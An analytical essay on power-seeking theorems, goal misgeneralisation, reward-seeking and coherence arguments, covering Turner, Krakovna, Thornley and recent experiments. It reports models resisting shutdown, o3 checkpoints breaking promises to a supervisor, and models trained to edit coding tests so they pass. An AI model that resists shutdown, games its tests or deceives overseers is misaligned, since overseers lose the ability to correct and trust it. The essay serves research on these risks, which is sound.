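The answer depends on whether we shuffle the values of actions or of final outcomes. The player has five possible actions at the start, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die without climbing down. A rule that attaches values to the five actions will pick one of the other four under most settings of those values, so the player usually dies. A rule that attaches values to final outcomes will usually favour an outcome that requires staying alive, so the player usually climbs down. The theorem covers both rules, but only the second looks like power-seeking.

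Turner and Tadepalli do prove that one simple learner is retargetable over actions. The learner chooses 100 times among five actions with fixed values. If 20% of the time it tries an action other than the one it currently rates highest, the probability that it never tries the best action is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Swapping the value of climbing down with that of any of the other four actions therefore changes what the learner learns, which makes it fourfold retargetable.

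Turner and Tadepalli start their analysis of outcomes with an agent that can bring about any screen the game could show after 1,000 steps and picks the one with the highest reward. Some of these screens, the outside screens, are possible only if the player has left the first room. Let n be the number of outside screens divided by the number of other screens, rounded down. We can match each of the other screens with n outside screens of its own, so at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. If there were 1,000,000 outside screens and 500 others, n would be 2,000. Turner and Tadepalli don't count the screens, but they reasonably take the ratio to be very large, because scores, inventories and rooms can combine in so many ways.

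Most of these reward functions would look like random noise to a person, since they give every screen an unrelated number. Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider rewards that add up a weight for each item the player holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, and we can swap the key's weight with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet, so n = 3. The tendency to leave remains, but restricting the reward function to a form that someone might actually write lowers the guaranteed ratio from perhaps thousands to three.

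Both proofs assume an exact maximiser, and a trained agent might never find the sword. DQN, an early method for training deep networks by reinforcement learning, scored zero in this game in experiments published in 2015. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never even reached the first key. The agent needs that key to leave the room, so it would receive no reward during training, whatever weights the developers chose. It would therefore behave the same way in every case, like the stubborn rule. This inference from a published score is sound, but it did not require running DQN with different weights.

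Suppose a better algorithm can also explore three rooms beyond the first, where there is a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if its agent stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights would then send the agent to get the sword, so the algorithm is retargetable. They also list finishing with both items as a possibility. An agent that could do this would leave the first room under any positive weights, which supports their conclusion more directly. They think that Go-Explore, a later method much better at exploring, is even more retargetable.

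They have to exclude reward functions that give every item the same weight, because swapping equal weights does nothing and they expect inductive bias to keep the trained agent in the first room. The exclusion is harmless in this game, but it shows how training can favour an outcome for reasons that counting reward functions leaves out. Turner gives a similar example. Suppose there are a trillion actions, of which two lead to chocolate and the rest are split between two other outcomes. A learner with 100 attempts has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of finding the chocolate. Moving the reward to the chocolate will almost never change what it learns, although chocolate is one of only three outcomes.

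The argument as a whole has these steps:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| An n-fold retargetable procedure favours the larger set by at least n to 1 in each orbit | Proof |
| An exact maximiser tends to leave the first room | Proof, given that more screens lie outside |
| With item weights, the ratio is at least 3 to 1 | Proof, for exact maximisers |
| DQN is not retargetable away from the first room | Inference from a published score |
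| An algorithm that can explore four rooms is retargetable | Semi-formal argument |
| More impressive algorithms are often more retargetable | Speculation, in the authors' own description |
| Different rewards would give a highly trained agent different internal goals | Speculation, in the authors' own description |
| Advanced reinforcement learning will usually train power-seeking agents | Prediction that depends on the speculation |

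### The limits and the forecast

The last rows of the table extend the argument from a video game to the real world. Turner and Tadepalli reason that developers can use a good training algorithm for many tasks, which suggests that changing the reward will change what the trained agent does. They thought agents in 2022 were safe only because those agents couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. Better training would remove that obstacle.

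This shows why competence is necessary for retargetability, but not that it is sufficient. An agent might be able to carry out a plan to gain power and still have a strong bias against it that a different reward function would not easily overcome. Turner's example is imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy the behaviour in its data. No utility function steers the agent, and it inherits a bias towards the behaviour it copies. Language models begin by learning to predict human text, so the theorem can apply only to their later training with rewards. It then matters how far that training can redirect what the model has already learned.

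In their discussion of limitations, Turner and Tadepalli write that their results "do not prove that we will build unaligned AI agents which seek power". They list situations where the results don't apply or aren't worrying, such as when an AI system shares human interests or its decision-making isn't retargetable. A few lines later, they conclude that once reinforcement learning is sufficiently advanced, "the trained agents will tend to seek power over the world".

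The two statements are consistent if "tend" means "for most settings of the reward function", as it does in the theorem. A reader who forgets that definition will take the second statement as a forecast about the agents that companies will build. That forecast depends on the speculative steps in the table and on an assumption about which reward functions companies will choose.

Turner's announcement of the paper also encouraged confidence. He described the results as extremely broad and stressed that they no longer required optimal policies, full observability (an agent that sees the complete state of its environment) or a finite number of options. The theorem's premises do omit these assumptions, but Turner and Tadepalli write in the paper that they don't see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. The theorem can still be very hard to use where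 the omitted assumptions fail, because someone has to show that the procedure in question is retargetable.

### Turner's changing verdicts

Turner's opinion of this work fell steadily after he published it. When he announced the new paper online in February 2023, he wrote that it, unlike the first, "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents and training processes". But he already had doubts, and had put off sharing the paper because he thought common worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided and feared that the result would make them worse. He also thought that both papers encouraged the mistaken assumption that trained agents aim at reward, the first strongly and the second less so. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli warn that training with a reward function doesn't ensure that an agent will pursue that reward in new situations.

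Later in 2023, Turner was much more critical in a response to *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which applies retargetability to the goals that a network could have learned from its training data. He wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking and that he would "sometimes fantasize about retracting one or both papers". He complained that describing an agent's possible goals as reward functions made readers worse at reasoning about real trained systems. In the same exchange, he said that he still considered power-seeking reasonably likely, so he was rejecting only this way of arguing for it.

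In a 2024 essay against counting arguments for AI scheming, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers of them. He said he was not arguing that alignment is easy, and he still worried about misuse and about people deliberately turning AI models into autonomous agents and giving them large projects.

The author's reasons for his regret hold up, although the regret itself isn't evidence against the theorem and none of these criticisms concerns an error in the proof. The number rule, which was in the paper from the start, is enough to show that a count of settings predicts nothing until we know how people choose among them. But calling the theorem "irrelevant" goes too far, because it is still useful for identifying a property of training procedures that researchers can measure.

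### How to test a training process

Turner proposed such a test himself. Researchers can't train agents on every reward function, but they can train them on a variety in a simulated environment and see how easily their behaviour changes. If reasonable changes to the reward don't redirect the agents, the retargetability of the training process can't explain why they seek power.

For example, suppose an agent can finish an episode either switched off or in one of nine other places. A test could go as follows:

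1. Fix the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the amount of training.
2. Give the ten end points ten different rewards in some order. Train several networks from different initial weights and record how often they finish switched off.
3. For each order in which they usually finish switched off, swap the reward for being off with the reward for one of the other places. Train new networks from scratch and see whether they now usually stay on. Repeat this for each of the other eight places.

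If training produced an optimal agent every time, the networks would finish switched off only when being off had the highest reward, as it does in 10% of orders. All nine swaps would then work, and the process would be ninefold retargetable. If the networks always finished switched off because they couldn't find the way out, none of the swaps would work. If they always stayed on, the process would count as retargetable in the same trivial way as the random rule. That might be alarming, but it would come from a bias in the training process, not from the number of reward functions.

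There are 3,628,800 ways to order ten rewards, so researchers could test only a sample. The theorem would help them draw conclusions about the rest. Its proof also allows for exceptions. If each of n shuffles fails for at most a fraction δ of the settings that favour A, the same counting argument still shows that at least n(1 − δ) times as many settings favour B as favour A. With nine swaps and a 10% failure rate, the ratio is at least 8.1 to 1. Retargetability is therefore a more practical premise than optimality, because a moderate departure from it weakens the conclusion only moderately.

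The test could also check the claim that better algorithms are more retargetable. Turner suggested rewarding agents for reaching different parts of a Minecraft world. He expected weak agents to wander near the starting point whatever the reward, and more competent agents to tend to make the same preparations for most destinations, such as taming a horse or finding the Nether, a region where each step covers eight times the distance. If these preparations did not become more common as agents became more capable, that would count against the forecast.

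To learn about the agents that people will build, researchers would then have to replace the random orders with reward functions that developers use, and weight each one by how often they use it. A result from a small simulation might also not carry over to a large language model, which has already learned a great deal before it receives any reward. Turner also noted that sufficiently capable agents might hide how easily training can redirect them, so a reassuring result would then be weak evidence.

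## Which goals, if any, training puts into a network

The power-seeking theorems take an agent's goal as given, so they don't establish what goal a trained network has, or whether it has one. To address this, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind assumed in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that a network learns some goal that fits its training data. They proved that most such goals would lead the network to avoid shutdown in a certain kind of new situation.

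### Goals that fit the same data

Different goals can produce exactly the same behaviour during training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had required the same actions throughout training, so both goals had earned the same rewards.

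In goal misgeneralisation, a network competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though the feedback in training was correct. Ngo and colleagues contrast this with capability misgeneralisation, in which the network becomes incompetent. They describe an agent that earned rewards by opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Keys were scarce in training, and when researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. A better understanding of the environment would help an incompetent agent, but it could make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing that goal.

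Krakovna and Kramar define a training-compatible goal as a reward function for which the network's behaviour is optimal in every state it visited during training. The training-compatible goal set contains all such functions. For the CoinRun agent, it includes both goals above and a vast number of stranger ones, such as rewarding reaching the coin in the training levels and standing still in all others. Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training picks the network's goal uniformly at random from this set.

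### The proof for a new situation

Suppose the agent reaches a state unlike any it saw in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to more new states. No reward is negative, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once.

The proof compares shutdown with recurrent states, which are states the agent can keep returning to with certainty. Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state if the agent heads for it, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ⁻¹. If the agent first reaches the state at step k and then stays there,

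V = γᵏ⁻¹ + γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + … = γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ).

A state qualifies for the proof if V is greater than 1, which makes repeated visits to it worth more than a single visit to the shutdown state at the same reward. A state that the agent reaches at step 3 and then holds qualifies if γ² > 1 − γ, which requires γ above about 0.62. The threshold rises to about 0.82 for a state first reached at step 10 and about 0.97 for one first reached at step 100. A more patient agent therefore has more qualifying states.

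Now suppose the agent strictly prefers shutdown under some training-compatible goal. Let T be the reward for shutdown and R the reward for a qualifying state. The agent could have gone to the qualifying state instead, so T > V·R ≥ R. If we swap the two rewards, going to the qualifying state is worth V·T and shutdown is worth R. Since

V·T > T > R,

the agent now avoids shutdown. The swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training, so Krakovna and Kramar count the new goal as training-compatible too.

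With n qualifying states, there are n such swaps, and each produces a different goal because it puts the largest of these n + 1 rewards on a different state. By the counting argument for retargetable procedures, goals that avoid shutdown outnumber goals that choose it by at least n to 1 in every orbit (the set of a reward function's shuffled versions). So among goals that strictly prefer one or the other, at least n/(n + 1) prefer to avoid shutdown. If nine states qualify, this is at least 90%.

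Krakovna and Kramar don't take enough care with the case where the agent could have reached the new states from familiar ones. A large reward in the new states might then have made the agent's training behaviour suboptimal, in which case the new goal would not be training-compatible. This isn't a problem in CoinRun, where an agent can't walk from one level into another.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold:

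- The agent learns a goal during training.
- The goal is a random choice from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The theorem depends heavily on its ban on negative rewards. Suppose the agent can reach any of nine states in one step and stay there, and γ = 0.9, so V = 10. If all ten rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times the highest of the other nine. This has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, far below the theorem's limit of 10%. But if the rewards are uniform between −1 and 0, the agent prefers shutdown about 65% of the time, because staying on brings a penalty at every step. Designers sometimes give an agent a small penalty per step to encourage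 speed.

The last assumption in the list separates the new situation so thoroughly from the old ones that the training data provide no information about the rewards there. Fitting the data then does not limit the goals that matter, and the result is much the same as the earlier theorem applied to a region the training data did not cover. A real network, however, uses the same weights everywhere, so what it learned from familiar inputs affects what it does with new ones.

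### The mouse and the cheese

In an online discussion of the result, Turner argued that researchers already knew its assumptions were poor approximations of some trained networks. His main example was a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In every training maze, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and the network received a reward only when the mouse reached the cheese.

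When researchers put the cheese elsewhere in new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was close to the corner, or only a few steps from where the routes to the two places split.

A goal chosen at random from those compatible with training predicts the mouse's behavior very poorly. Suppose each new maze has 100 open squares and the goal gives each square an independent random reward. A patient mouse will settle on the cheese or the corner square in only 2% of mazes. The chance of it doing so in ten mazes in a row is about 1 in 100 quadrillion.

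Turner preferred the hypothesis that a network develops motivations related to obvious correlates of the rewards it received. Before seeing how the network behaved in new mazes, he predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top right and search harder for cheese once there. This prediction was informal, and one participant complained that words like "motivations" were too vague to test. Turner replied that people could still check his prediction about where the mouse would go.

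Another participant, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, thought the proof didn't need the assumption Turner was attacking. A network can behave as if it maximises a reward function even if nothing inside it represents one, just as a moving object conserves momentum even if a label on it gives the wrong value. The mouse's route can have several influences and still be optimal for some reward function.

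Turner accepted that one can nearly always find such a function after seeing the behaviour, but his main point was that a function chosen this way doesn't help anyone predict the behaviour. He and his collaborators had sketched one for the mouse. It gives more value to squares nearer the top right and a constant bonus for sharing a square with the cheese. The sketch also assumes that the mouse discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubted that it would fit the data in detail, and weakly suspected that the mouse's priorities changed with its position. In his reply, Filan was defending the assumption that the network has a goal in a very weak sense, but not the random draw, which the proof also needs.

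Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set can't generally predict how a network will behave in situations so different from training, but replied that it can still predict a tendency to seek power. Her position is coherent, since one can predict that a particular lottery ticket will probably lose without knowing which ticket will win. Turner then acknowledged that he had confused two claims. He accepted that power-seeking follows from the assumptions, and objected only that the assumptions are improbable.

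The lottery-ticket forecast assumes a fair draw of goals, and the maze is evidence that training doesn't make one. Krakovna's better reply was that Turner's "motivations" would probably lead to some power-seeking too, because power goes along with many of the things that training rewards. For example, a mouse can't reach either the cheese or the corner if someone has switched it off. But this argument depends on which goals the network learned, so the n-to-1 ratio no longer supports it.

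Whether a network has goals also depends on whether it plans. Ngo and colleagues describe a network as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcomes. They regard it as an open question how far networks without a separate planning component do this. AlphaZero, a chess program that has such a component, learned recognisable concepts such as king safety. The mouse could reach the cheese just by reacting to the picture of the maze, and there is no reason to expect a network that works this way to resist shutdown unless training also taught it a reaction to shutdown.

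The apparent goal can change as training continues. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent learned to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the others. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. Its regret, the gap between its return and the best possible one, fell in steps as the estimated complexity of its policy rose. Stopping training early would have produced an agent with a different apparent goal, and a uniform draw from a fixed set cannot represent this sequence.

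Krakovna said the result was not meant for language models. Turner saw no assumption that excluded them until someone pointed out that fine-tuning often penalises a language model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy for a single choice picks each option with probability proportional to p₀·e^(r/β), where p₀ is the starting model's probability of picking that option and r is its reward.

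Suppose the starting model would resist shutdown one time in 1,000, and β = 0.2. If resisting earns 1 and complying earns 0, the best policy resists about 13% of the time, whereas an exact reward maximiser always resists. If we swap the rewards, the best policy almost never resists. It complies more often than it resists in both cases, so swapping the rewards doesn't retarget it. The penalty makes the best policy depend on the starting model's habits, which the theorem leaves out.

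### Whether reward becomes the goal

A more common assumption than a random goal is that reinforcement learning produces an agent that wants reward. Turner argued against this in a 2022 essay called "Reward is not the optimization target". Reward is part of the procedure that adjusts a network, and it doesn't follow that the network will aim at it. In a simple version of that procedure, a network with parameters θ takes an action a, which it had probability π(a) of taking, and receives a reward R. The computer then replaces θ with

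θ + ε·R·∂log π(a)/∂θ.

The reward R determines how strongly the update makes the action more likely. For example, suppose a network with a single parameter x chooses A over B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and x starts at 0. If it chooses A and receives a reward of 1, and the learning rate ε is 0.1, the update raises x to 0.05 and the probability of A from 50% to about 51.2%. The network never received R as an input, and nothing in it has to represent R. Similarly, a mouse can learn to like corners or cheese without a concept of reward.

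This argument shows that a network can earn high rewards without seeking them, but it doesn't rule out a network that does seek them. A language model trained on text about machine learning could infer that a grader will score its answer, and write whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. If the grader gives high scores to what the developers intended, this model will give the same answers as one that does what they intended. Both will receive the same rewards, so the rewards can't be used to distinguish them.

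### The experiments on o3 and gpt-oss-120b

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of model. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This definition allows for Turner's point, because a model that earns high rewards through habit alone doesn't count as reward-seeking.

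One method changes what a model believes about its grader and observes whether its behaviour changes. Researchers fine-tune the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that present the grader's preference as fact. They do this rather than just state the preference in a prompt because a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test and choose whatever it thinks will pass. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on it, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

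A change in behaviour could still be ambiguous. If a model reads that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it as well. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred one style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore give the grader and another authority opposite preferences. They fine-tune two copies of the model:

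1. In copy 1, the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative.
2. In copy 2, the grader prefers the alternative and users prefer f.

The gap is the rate at which copy 1 uses style f minus the rate at which copy 2 does. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The styles are deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's rivals are users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

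To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it measured the version trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mainly to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the extra training did shift it towards users. That is plausible, but it means the method is better evidence about changes in a model than about whom the model favours overall.

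They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader over each of its three rivals grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests the model was not just becoming more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but mixed on two other sets they examined closely.

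In the task about promises, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing the job. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing tasks and a leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
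|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents thus changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. Most of the change at the late checkpoint came from the documents about a grader that rewarded honesty, which made the model far more honest. The documents didn't teach it to break promises, since 87% is close to its rate before it read any of them. The checkpoints differed similarly when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report.

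Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Redwood rewarded the models for passing coding tests, and they learned to edit the tests. On one style feature in the short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit tests. These comparisons are separate from the trend during o3's training.

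The evidence for that trend comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on false documents may also change a model in ways that nobody checked for. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always increases reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warned that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up.

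The o3 results are still fairly good evidence that reward can become part of what guides a network, a possibility Turner's argument left open. They are also evidence against the idea that training picks at random from the goals compatible with it, because a uniform random choice would almost never land on a goal of following whatever the grader is said to want. But they don't show that o3 had one fixed reward function. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, and a model might think about graders while writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

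### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

How likely the trend in o3 is to recur depends on what caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The essay *Physics of RL* offers one hypothesis about such pressures, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

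The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, shows in a simple case how selection spreads a trait. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of every kind of answer by its average reward w and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If z measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/average w,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to earn more. For example, suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of answers. Those answers succeed 80% of the time and the others 60%. The average success rate is 62% and the covariance is 0.018, so after one round the share of answers that involve thinking about the grader rises by 2.9 points to 12.9%. After ten rounds it is about 66%.

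Training can make a trait more common even when the reward doesn't depend on it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a simulated policy learned to choose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, not on the traits. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

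The equation also shows when selection can't change z. If none of the model's answers involve reasoning about its grader, z stays at 0, however useful the trait would be. And if answers with and without the trait earn the same reward on average, their shares don't change. So when a grader always rewards exactly what developers intended, this kind of selection doesn't favor reward-seeking over doing what they intended.

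Diverse training environments can favor a general strategy because it can be reinforced in all of them. Suppose training includes 1,000 rewarded attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a habit that works only there can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit can be reinforced at most 10 times, but a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced 1,000 times. In the toy model behind *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out much rarer than local habits and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough.

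This reasoning applies to a real training run only if reward-seeking occurs at least occasionally at the start and earns about as much as the local habits or more. Reward-seeking must also be similar enough inside the network across environments that reinforcing it in one strengthens it in the others. The computing budget could matter too, because with 100 times as many attempts, each local habit would get as much practice as before.

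Doing what the user wants also works across environments, so training on varied environments might strengthen it as much as it strengthens reward-seeking, as long as graders reward what users want. The hypothesis about reward-seeking depends on how often graders reward something else, such as code that passes its tests without solving the problem. Developers can measure how often this happens and partly control it by improving their graders.

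### What tests of shutdown can show

In tests during 2025 and 2026, some leading language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, at rates that varied widely with the model and the wording of its instructions. This is worrying whatever the cause, and several causes are possible. The model may have learned to work around obstacles because training rewarded finished tasks. It may predict that a grader will give it no credit for an unfinished one. It may be imitating stories about AI in its training text.

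The power-seeking theorems concern a mechanism in which an agent avoids shutdown because most of the goals it could have had would be better served by staying on. Testing a single finished model can't confirm this mechanism, however often the model resists shutdown, because its behaviour reflects only one of those goals. Researchers would need something like Turner's proposed test, which involves training many networks with different rewards.

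## Whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

Tarsney's results about power and many of Turner and Tadepalli's examples concern expected utility maximisers. The maze experiments and the tests on o3 did not establish that trained networks maximise expected utility. The coherence argument offers a reason to expect that any sufficiently capable agent will do so, however it was trained. According to this argument, other agents can be exploited, and strong optimisation removes that weakness.

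### The argument from exploitation

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He applied it to advanced AI in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on a website of technical explanations. The argument has two premises:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situations. Such a strategy leaves the agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another available one.
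2. Strong and general optimisation removes dominated behaviour wherever a better alternative is cheap to find.

It follows that a highly optimised agent will look to us like an expected utility maximiser.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with pizza. Suppose a customer prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and will pay a cent for each swap to a preferred slice. The customer starts with $1 and a mushroom slice, and pays to swap the slice for pineapple, then for onion, then for mushroom. The customer now has a mushroom slice again, but only 97 cents. After 33 rounds of these three swaps, the customer has one cent left. Philosophers call a sequence of trades like this a money pump.

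In support of the second premise, Yudkowsky describes how such behaviour might disappear. The agent could notice the waste and change itself, its programmers could notice it, or reinforcement learning could favour behaviour that doesn't waste resources. In each case, the loss of resources is enough to cause the change, even if nobody objects to the behaviour as irrational.

His conclusion is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, so he predicts only that people won't be able to say in advance where a highly optimised agent will be incoherent. He reasons that if a person can foresee a harmful mistake, the agent should be able to foresee and avoid it. He also lists ways the argument could fail. Some incoherence might do the agent no harm, there might be an undiscovered alternative to expected utility, or developers might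 build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware, without much general optimisation. He advises developers not to let the safety of their methods depend on the conclusion.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

People often cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s as the mathematics behind this argument. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

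- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

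An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The proof constructs that function from the preferences. Suppose an agent's favourite topping is onion, followed by pineapple and then mushroom. A gamble gives it onion with probability p and mushroom otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, the gamble goes from worse than pineapple to better, and the axioms guarantee exactly one value of p at which the agent is indifferent between the two. If this value is 0.7, we set the utilities of onion, pineapple and mushroom to 1, 0.7 and 0. Independence then lets us replace pineapple with the gamble wherever it appears. For example, an even chance of pineapple or mushroom is as good as a 35% chance of onion and mushroom otherwise. We can reduce every lottery over these toppings to some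 chance of onion this way, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

This is a representation theorem, which means it compactly describes preferences that already meet certain conditions. It doesn't involve trades, losses or exploitation, and it provides no reason to think that any particular agent meets the conditions. Anyone who uses it in the coherence argument must also argue that an agent will suffer for violating each axiom.

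### The pump against incomplete preferences

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent can be forced to choose and still not meet this requirement, because lacking a preference isn't always indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten $1 bills each will take whichever pile gains an eleventh. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person who can't decide between these might still be undecided after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

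A trader can use a money pump against such an agent, based on one that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The agent starts with the egg and $10. It prefers this to the egg alone, but has a preferential gap between the album and the egg, with or without the $10. The trader offers the album for the egg and the $10, and then offers the egg back for the album. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but if it makes both, it loses $10. If it decides on each swap by tossing a coin, it makes both with probability 1/4.

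This pump is weaker than the one with pizza, because the agent's preferences never require it to make a losing trade. Thornley proposes blocking the pump with a rule against choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent that has traded the egg and $10 for the album will then refuse to trade the album for the egg alone.

Thornley also proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. B and C can't both be worse than A, because the agent would have foreseen this and taken A. The rule could force the agent to act against its preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left C, which is worse than B. But C would then also be worse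 than A, by transitivity, so the agent would have taken A.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends money pumps for all four axioms, has a stronger version in which the agent's preferences compel every step. It relies on the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on options the agent has already passed up. Thornley's rule violates this principle. Philosophers can debate whether that is irrational, but a forecast about AI systems depends on whether they will follow such a rule. Thornley thinks they have good reason to, since it protects them without requiring them to act against their own preferences.

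Thornley says the rule protects against every money pump for completeness, which seems too strong. Suppose the agent starts with the egg alone, can swap it for the album, and can then swap the album for the egg and $10. If it keeps the egg, it hasn't broken the rule, because it had not previously turned down anything better, but it has missed $10 it could have had. Thornley makes the same criticism of an earlier rule from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for things it strictly prefers. A better rule would have the agent compare whole plans at the outset, reject any plan that ends worse than another, and stick to one of the rest. An agent can follow this rule without completing its preferences.

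Sticking to a plan is harder for an agent that violates independence. Yudkowsky adapts an example from the economist Maurice Allais, in which most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, the first preference requires $1 million to have a utility above 0.9 and the second requires it to be below 0.9, so no utility function fits both.

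To exploit this, a trader tosses a coin to decide whether the agent plays. A switch determines whether the prize is $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, the agent pays a cent to move the switch to $5 million, because it prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the toss lets it play, it then prefers the certain million and pays another cent to move the switch back. The agent could refuse to pay the second cent, but it would be acting against its preference at that moment. The album's owner, who has no preference for the egg, does not face this conflict. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume complete preferences, so an agent with incomplete preferences could escape them as well.

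### Whether any coherence theorem exists

Thornley's main claim is that no theorem supports the first premise of the coherence argument. For each theorem that people cite, he compares the premise with what the theorem establishes:

| Theorem | Conclusion | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | A link between violations and losses |
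| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | A link between violations and losses |
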